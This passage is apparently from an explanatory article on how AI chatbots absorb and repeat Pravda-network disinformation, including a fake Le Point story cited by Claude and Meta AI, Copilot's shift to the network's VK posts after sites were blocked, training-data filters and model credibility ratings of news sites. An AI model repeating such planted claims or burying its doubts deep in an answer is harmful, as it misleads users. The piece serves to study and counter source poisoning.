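One falsehood Claude repeated was that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. The story came from a fake video with the magazine's logo, and Claude cited a Pravda site that had repeated it. In NPR's test, Meta AI also attributed the story to *Le Point*, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

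The Pravda site is the only evidence that *Le Point* published the claim, so a careful reader would ask how reliable the site is before considering the magazine's reputation. A bad source can attribute its claims to a respectable publisher and so exploit a chatbot that does pay attention to reputation.

Developers can block known sites, but a list of blocked addresses doesn't cover what the same publisher posts elsewhere. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Exposing the sites can also make chatbots more likely to find them. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that search engines may rank the sites higher because so many critical articles link to them.

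Developers can also remove a source before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, describes a filter that excludes the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the training text. A model trained this way might do well in an audit without learning that the network is unreliable. Since most companies reveal little about their filters, a good score doesn't show that a chatbot has discounted a source.

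### Good ratings of bad sites

When asked directly, models rate well-known news sites fairly accurately. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models correctly classified over 90% of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers, considers high or low in credibility. Judged against NewsGuard's ratings, the models were much more likely to call a reliable site unreliable if it leaned to the right. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a model that handles text and images rated eight news brands, and its ratings correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores, although with so few brands the true figure could be much lower.

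These results look better than the correlation of 0.41 that Ashkinaze and colleagues found across 132 news sites, presumably because famous brands and extreme cases are easier to judge. Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes its ratings online, so a model may have learned some of them in training. This hardly matters to a user, but a model that has memorised a rating may not be able to assess a site that nobody has rated.

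Models judge unfamiliar sites by their names. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.3, which rated witneygazette.com as medium in credibility because it appeared to be a local newspaper for an English town, though it wasn't. The Pravda network keeps adding sites, many with names like News-Kiev.ru that suggest a local news outlet. Models are therefore likely to be worst at rating sites like these.

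An accurate rating may not help either, since models often fail to act on their own ratings unless the prompt asks for one first. People seldom ask a chatbot to rate a website. A user might instead ask why Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network, which he didn't do, and the chatbot would have to check the reliability of the site making that claim without being asked. The audits don't show whether a chatbot that cited a Pravda article would have rated the site as unreliable. Auditors could find out by asking it to rate the site in a separate conversation.

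Users can ask the chatbot to make this check. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that he recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, and that the second answer is usually better.
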